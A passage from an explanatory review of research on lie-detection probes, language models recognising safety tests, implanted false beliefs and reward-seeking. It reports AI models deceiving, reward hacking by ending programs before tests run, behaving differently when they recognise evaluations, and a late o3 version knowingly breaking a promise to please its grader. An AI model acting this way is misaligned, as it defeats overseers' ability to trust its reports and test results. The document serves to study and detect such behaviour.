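| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
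| Replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The near-chance result for the probe on the answer understates how much it had picked up. Its score on a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold for calling an answer a lie fell from 0.91 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. So it still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but the threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary conversations, was badly placed. An earlier result also depended on how the threshold was set. In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that this kind of probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and the figure fell to 73.2% after they corrected it.

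A language model that read the trained models' reasoning did best, at 0.82. This comparison favours it, because the researchers had kept only lies whose underlying belief was visible in the reasoning. This bias is hard to avoid, because showing that a model secretly believes something is already a kind of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies they can detect in some other way.

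Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector can serve as one auditing tool among several, even if it responds to misbehaviour in general. The strong hope is that it can support claims such as "with at least 95% probability, this model does not believe it has a certain goal". They consider the strong hope well out of reach for now, though all their detectors did better on more capable models when instructions led the models to lie.

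A narrower method tests whether a model recognises the right answer, without trying to tell whether it is lying. Police examiners sometimes show a suspect the true detail of a crime among invented ones and look for a stronger reaction to it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts this method to activations. Its probe compares the activations for the right option in a multiple-choice question with the average for the wrong ones. When eight models were told to answer wrongly, the probe identified the right option 70 to 87% of the time, compared with 28 to 40% on questions the models could not answer even when trying to answer correctly. After training meant to remove the knowledge, recognition fell to about the level for these unknown questions. Friedman and Duede would count reactions across many situations as better evidence than a single internal signal such as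 this one.

There is also some evidence that models use the recognition direction. When Dingeto added it to a wrong option, Google's Gemma-2-9B chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. But the probe might be detecting which option an examiner would mark correct instead of which option is true. These are nearly always the same option in an exam. The distinction hardly matters for finding out whether a model is hiding an ability, since a model that can identify the examiner's answer is able to pass. It would matter if someone used the probe to find out what a model believes about a question on which examiners are wrong.

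### Recognising a test

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves similarly when nobody is testing it. Laboratories therefore look for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise tests. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report released with the model in June 2026, describes a significant increase in how often the model says it is being tested. Anthropic adds that the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

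Such remarks have already affected what laboratories and evaluators are willing to conclude. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld the full results of three groups of extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail. The model had often said they looked like tests. Because the scenarios were so similar, Anthropic expected it to have recognised them even when it did not say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model for similar reasons. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

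A model's written output may not reliably show what it has recognised. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about oversight or feedback that lies outside the scenario, and warns that such reasoning may not remain visible in what a model writes as it reasons. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic searched Claude Mythos Preview's activations for unspoken awareness and studied the effect of suppressing it.

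Judged by accuracy alone, the evidence looks good. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found that linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B could separate test prompts from real use and correctly classified existing safety tests as tests. Heidari and colleagues found a similar distinction in six open models. In each model, the probe at the best layer scored a random test prompt as more test-like than a random user's prompt over 70% of the time.

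Tests also tend to look different from conversations, however. A probe that detects multiple-choice questions would do well on most such data. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separates the two properties:

| | Looks like a benchmark | Looks like a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Comes from a test | Standard test question | Conversational test item |
| Comes from a user | User's request rewritten in test format | User's request as written |

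*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) used data with this design to check whether models could tell which prompts were tests. Gemma-2-9B scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.508 on this data. It labelled nearly everything in benchmark format as a test, including users' requests. This is the same kind of failure as with negation, where a property that usually accompanies the target is detected instead of the target itself.

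The design may be too strict, though. A person who saw a user's request rewritten as a multiple-choice question could reasonably think it was a test, and we would not conclude that she lacked the concept. Nayan and colleagues also report that probes trained on pairs that separate format from context recover a genuine signal for context. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports a shift towards context in larger models, which would make results from small models a poor guide to leading models.

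### What steering changes

If a model uses its representation of being in a test, changing that representation should change what it does. When Heidari and colleagues steered four of the models towards the test side of the probe's direction, the models' references to being in a test rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. But the direction came from pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Steering a model along it might therefore just make the model talk about evaluators, much as an earlier experiment made Claude describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

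Without steering, the probe's reading correlated only weakly with which prompts a model would describe as tests. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and for most models a random direction did about as well. The models rarely mentioned tests, which makes any correlation hard to detect. The distinction was also decodable in base models, which had been trained only to predict text. Exam questions and chat messages continue differently, so distinguishing them would help a model predict text even if it had no concept of being tested.

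In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua et al. (2026) trained a model to add type hints (notes on what kind of value a piece of code expects) more often in tests than in ordinary use, so they knew how it should behave in each setting. Steering then made it write code in tests as it did in ordinary use. They had found the steering direction in the model before this training, so the new habit seems to rely on a representation that already existed. This is good evidence that a model can use such a representation, but it doesn't show that other models do, because the researchers created the link between tests and behaviour themselves.

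Evidence from safety tests is mixed. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering towards test awareness made some models carry out more harmful requests in realistic tasks, but with Alibaba's Qwen3, steering towards unawareness doubled the rate of compliance with harmful requests. Either effect could be a sensible response to recognising a test, since a model might behave better because someone is grading it or worse because nobody will get hurt. Herrmann and Levinstein described this difficulty for the criterion of use, where the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do.

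Changes in prompts are no easier to interpret. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests, and the models complied with 18.0% on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the researchers added a statement that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when they instead added a statement that the situation was real. If the models had become more careful because they recognised a test, we would not expect the opposite message to have an even larger effect. Perhaps both messages made the models take the request more seriously.

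Coherence is the hardest of the four standards to assess here. A model that believes it is in a test should also doubt that a real customer is waiting for the answer and expect someone to examine its work. If it learns that the customer is real, it should revise both views. A probe that sorts prompts into two groups can't show whether the model makes these connections, and neither can a steering experiment that measures one kind of behaviour.

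### Belief or working assumption?

Friedman and Duede think that even a state that met all four standards might not be a belief. They criticise a common approach to propositional interpretability, which tries to explain models in terms of attitudes such as beliefs and desires. In this approach, researchers list what beliefs do, then look for an internal state that does the same. But acceptance does most of these things too. During a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Her statements will be coherent, and the assumption will guide everything she does in court. The difference shows only when the situation changes, for instance if the client asks to look after the lawyer's children.

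A model might likewise treat a prompt as a test because it looks like one, without any settled view about where the prompt came from. To find out whether it has such a view, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what the model does. Friedman and Duede therefore want research to start from behaviour across many kinds of conversation, with different tools and histories. Borrowing an example from neuroscience, they argue that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather.

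Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside models partly because the models' behaviour seemed too limited to reveal beliefs. Models did not plan far ahead and could not be motivated by payments for honest forecasts. The first reason is weaker now that models work for hours as agents. But behavioural evidence is especially weak on whether a model recognises tests, because most of that evidence comes from tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Comparing tests with records of real use would help. Steering would also help if researchers could show that it changed only the model's view of its situation.

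Some safety claims do not depend on whether the model has beliefs. To show that test results may not carry over to ordinary use, an evaluator only needs to find an internal state that distinguishes testing from ordinary use and changes what the model does. Even a simple automatic response to the format of a prompt would make the results misleading. Showing that a model is lying requires more evidence, because a reflex can produce the same false answer. Unlike a lie, a reflex gives no reason to expect that the model will keep hiding the truth when someone asks about it in a new way.

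## Implanted facts: does a changed belief spread?

A lie detector is hard to test when nobody knows what the model believed. Some researchers therefore give a model a new belief, usually a false one, and see how far it spreads. Suppose a model believes that cakes bake at 450°F (232°C) instead of the usual 350°F (177°C). It should give the higher number when asked, but it should also write different recipes and expect bakery ovens to wear out sooner.

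### Edited facts and their consequences

The edit that made GPT-J place the Eiffel Tower in Rome usually carried over to paraphrases, but a paraphrase tests only the same fact. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested what else changes. If the footballer Lionel Messi joins a new team, he may also play in another league and live in another country. If the musician Prince turns out to have had another brother, that brother's siblings include Prince, but Prince's mother stays the same.

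Cohen and colleagues tested three methods of editing a model's weights. They counted only successful edits and questions the model could answer beforehand, yet average accuracy was just 38 to 66%. In a sample of failures, the models mostly gave a new wrong answer or none at all, rather than the old answer, so the edits seem to have disturbed the surrounding knowledge without reorganising it. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that accuracy falls further as questions require more steps from the edited fact.

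It isn't always clear what else should change after an edit. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes an edit that changes Alice's father to Carol. The edited model still names Rose as Alice's mother, which *ChainEdit* counts as a mistake because Carol is married to Mary. But parents are not always married to each other, so Rose may still be the correct answer.

Cohen and colleagues got their best results by leaving the model unedited and putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". With one Llama model, this beat a leading editing method by 29 percentage points. A model can evidently work out many consequences of a claim without believing it, just as anyone who knows some physics can say what would happen if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. Drawing the right consequences is therefore good evidence that a model understands a claim, but weak evidence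 that it believes the claim.

### Three ways to implant a fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, set out to measure belief itself. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, and compared three methods:

- Prompting: Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each fact, and the researchers put the most effective one at the start of the conversation.
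- Editing weights: a method called AlphaEdit replaced one association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F as the best temperature for baking cakes.
- Training on synthetic documents: a language model wrote 40,000 documents that took the false fact for granted, including news articles and textbook passages. Llama then trained on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

The documents for one fact came to about 20 million tokens and cost around $80 to generate. For each fact, the researchers first wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true. This partly deals with the problem of Alice's mother. If gravity followed an inverse-cube law, for instance, the year might have a different length or something else might compensate, and the description can specify which.

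### The cake at 450 degrees

Slocum and colleagues measure "belief depth", which is how much an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. Belief depth has three parts.

Generality is whether the model uses the fact in related tasks. To test this for the cake fact, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, discuss temperature-related safety in commercial bakeries, and roughly estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. Another model judged whether each answer was more consistent with 450°F or 350°F.

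An implanted fact is robust if the model still holds to it under scrutiny. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a text containing the implanted claim, and had a second model argue with it over four turns. In a separate experiment, they implanted facts in Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it answers. In one transcript, the model mentioned that 350°F was common advice, weighed it against 450°F and chose 450°F.

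To examine the model's internal representations, they trained a truth probe on ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to new pairs of statements. In a pair about the cake, one statement would give 450°F and the other 350°F. The implant counts as successful if the probe labels the 450°F statement true and the 350°F statement false.

Document training did well on all three measures, except with the most implausible facts. Editing weights did badly on all three. Prompted models used the false fact in related tasks and passed the ordinary probe, but often dropped the claim when challenged. The table gives the results of document training for claims of different plausibility. The last column comes from a stricter probe on a smaller model.

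| Kind of claim | Example | Usually survives challenge? | Can the stricter probe tell it from a true fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Yes | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Yes | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes | Yes |
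| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Often not | Yes |

The result in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because the model often assigned the false version a higher probability than the true one even before training. The researchers had chosen surprising recent events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and in the false version nothing had happened.

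Across models with 1 to 72 billion weights, larger ones held the implanted facts at least as firmly as smaller ones, even though they know more that conflicts with a false fact. Document-style chats worked best on GPT-4.1, the most capable model tested. More reasoning made little difference. Qwen changed sides in at most 10% of its reasoning, even when the instructions encouraged it to look for contradictions. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training gives models no reason to question what they firmly believe, though that could change.

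### Where behaviour and probes disagree

The ordinary probe labelled the implanted claims true in prompted models, although those models often abandoned the claims under pressure. The probe may have been detecting what the model treated as true in that conversation. Similarly, probes in the earlier film-review example picked up Alice's opinion.

The disagreement was reversed for subtle technical errors. Models defended these claims, but the stricter probe could identify them as false. Slocum and colleagues trained this probe on implanted falsehoods, implanted truths and untouched facts, then tested it on topics absent from its training data. Because some implanted facts were true, the probe could not succeed just by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents.

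The probe may still have used other clues. When the researchers analyzed a probe of this kind, they found that it relied partly on features for how normal or surprising something is. The synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than web pages do, so the probe may have detected their tone. Slocum and colleagues conclude that a model can represent a claim differently without disbelieving it. But the probe also used features that respond to hypothetical scenarios. These are harder to dismiss, because a model that was only supposing the claim to be true might well represent it that way.

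The behaviour was not always consistent either. The model with the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. If a student did this, we would assume she had been going along with the question.

### Firm beliefs and poor understanding

In August 2022, 59% of Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents saying the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. When they showed the model a text with this false result and asked what was false, it made a muddled objection about a six-week abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed. The prompted model immediately gave the true result.

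The document-trained model clearly retains the claim, but this is little evidence of how well it understands the claim. Holding a belief firmly can even make it less coherent with the model's other beliefs. When researchers confronted such models with known facts that contradicted their implanted beliefs, the models often replied that the matter required a nuanced understanding and kept both the fact and the belief. Someone who understood the conflict would revise one of the two or explain how both could be true.

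Evidence from a simulated web search changed the models' beliefs much more than argument did. The original model was about as likely to accept search results that supported the false fact, so in both cases the models seem to have deferred to the source rather than weighed the evidence.

The tests of generality may also overstate how much the models worked out for themselves. One implanted fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether a finance course should teach psychology, the model said yes and cited the researchers and hedge fund invented as background for the fact. The fact was relevant, but using it this way required little inference. Training on a narrow topic can also make models bring it up too readily. Before the experimenters took precautions, one model with a false fact about the drug Relyvrio mentioned it in advice on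 careers in healthcare policy.

Slocum and colleagues found that models trained only on paraphrases of one description answered direct questions about the implanted fact roughly as well as models trained on varied documents, but did worse on questions about its consequences. They think variety forces the model to integrate the fact with what it already knows. However, a more varied collection is also more likely to spell out the consequences being tested. One could separate the two explanations by, for example, removing every document that mentions bakery equipment from the training data and then asking the model about maintenance costs.

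Other experiments found less spread. According to *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of a model's answers to direct questions, but not what it did in practical tasks.

### Could it be a pretence?

A model could act on a false fact because it has learned to pretend to believe it. Slocum and colleagues tested this by telling an unmodified model to pretend. That model did well on direct questions but usually stopped pretending when told to scrutinise its answers. It was also more likely than the document-trained model to abandon a plausible falsehood when repeating it would have caused harm.

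The researchers then tried to train a model to pretend, using chats that began with a notice that certain facts were false and an instruction to pretend they were true. When the researchers removed the notice after training, the model did not believe the facts. Labelling documents as false had much less effect. Models still came to believe all but the obvious falsehoods, even when the documents included a statement that they were meant to make models believe something false. So a model can learn to pretend, but the result looks different from what the documents normally produce.

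This is fairly strong evidence against pretence for plausible facts, but it would be weaker if a model had trained on the tests themselves. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small Qwen model to accept any claim that appeared in a special tag at the start of the prompt. On simple questions, the model acted on a new claim without mentioning the tag 9% of the time before training and 86% of the time after training on 10,000 other facts. They then rewarded the model for using the claim without citing its source, even in its reasoning.

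They also translated activations in the middle layers into words and counted how often "false", "wrong" and similar words appeared. These words were common when the original model processed a false claim in the tag, but the trained model processed a false claim much like a true one. By this measure too, it seemed to believe the claim. But this state depends on one line of the prompt, which makes it more like the lawyer's working assumption that her client is innocent than like a belief. When users pushed back, the model also gave in more often than models trained on a single fact did. Sutradhar and Roger warn that training against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust.

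A belief should also affect what a model learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, for example by ending a program before the tests can run. Models that learn to cheat can start to misbehave in unrelated situations, but telling them during training that cheating is acceptable largely prevents this. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by training a model on 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model passed belief tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, but after learning to cheat it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

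Documents that linked reward hacking with a new ethical stance did work as intended, so it may be easier to add an association than to override one. The first model's result shows that a model can pass the tests of belief depth without the belief having all the expected effects. It doesn't prove that the model lacked the belief, since a person can sincerely think a habit is harmless and still be changed by it.

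Implanting a belief does not make beliefs much easier to detect. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether an implant has worked is essentially the same problem as checking what an ordinary model believes. Still, for plausible facts, "belief" seems a reasonable word for what document training produces, because the models use such facts widely and hold them firmly. It is less clear that they understand the facts better than a model that has only been told to imagine they are true.

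### Knowing what people want

Inferring a model's beliefs from its behaviour requires some idea of its aims. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They implanted known beliefs and inferred the model's aims from its behaviour.

They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's outputs, teaches the model to please the grader. Normally the grader rewards what the developers want, so a model that cares about either will behave the same way. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore used synthetic documents to set the two against each other. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred f and the developers preferred the opposite, and another copy learned the reverse. If R is how often a copy does f, the model's leaning towards the grader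 is

R(grader wants f, developers don't) − R(developers want f, grader doesn't)

The documents described only what each party wanted, never what models did about it, so the models could not simply copy an example.

Early trials showed why the documents had to cover both parties. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required a certain style of code. The model inferred that the leadership must want to comply with EU law, and adopted the style. This spoiled the measurement, but it is good evidence that an implanted fact can spread through inference.

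The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. The first conflicts were about harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Later versions of the model sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. When the documents described conflicts between those other parties, the results changed much less over training.

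The researchers then made the conflict about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
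| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an example, the late version recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then considered what the grader would check and decided to make the promise and break it. It wrote in its reasoning, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." The model knew that its plan went against what the leadership wanted.

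Højmark and colleagues checked whether later versions were better at absorbing the documents, or more likely to remember them because they reason for longer, and found that neither explanation accounted for the change. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one of the style choices, it leaned towards the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

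The o3 results come from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and models did not always recall the implanted facts when they were relevant. The doubts about whether implanted beliefs are real also apply to this method. But the documents described two sets of wishes, so pretending to believe them would not by itself explain why a late version usually followed the grader's.

Evidence that a model understands what people want is therefore not evidence that it will act accordingly. A con artist has to understand what the victim wants, and a model can't knowingly disregard an instruction it doesn't understand. If a model breaks a promise because it misunderstood, a clearer explanation may help, but it won't help if the model understood and chose to do what the grader would reward instead.

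Good behaviour can mislead in the same way. When the grader rewarded honesty, the late version broke its promise 9% of the time, compared with 24% for the early version. Anyone who saw only these figures would conclude that training had made the model more honest.
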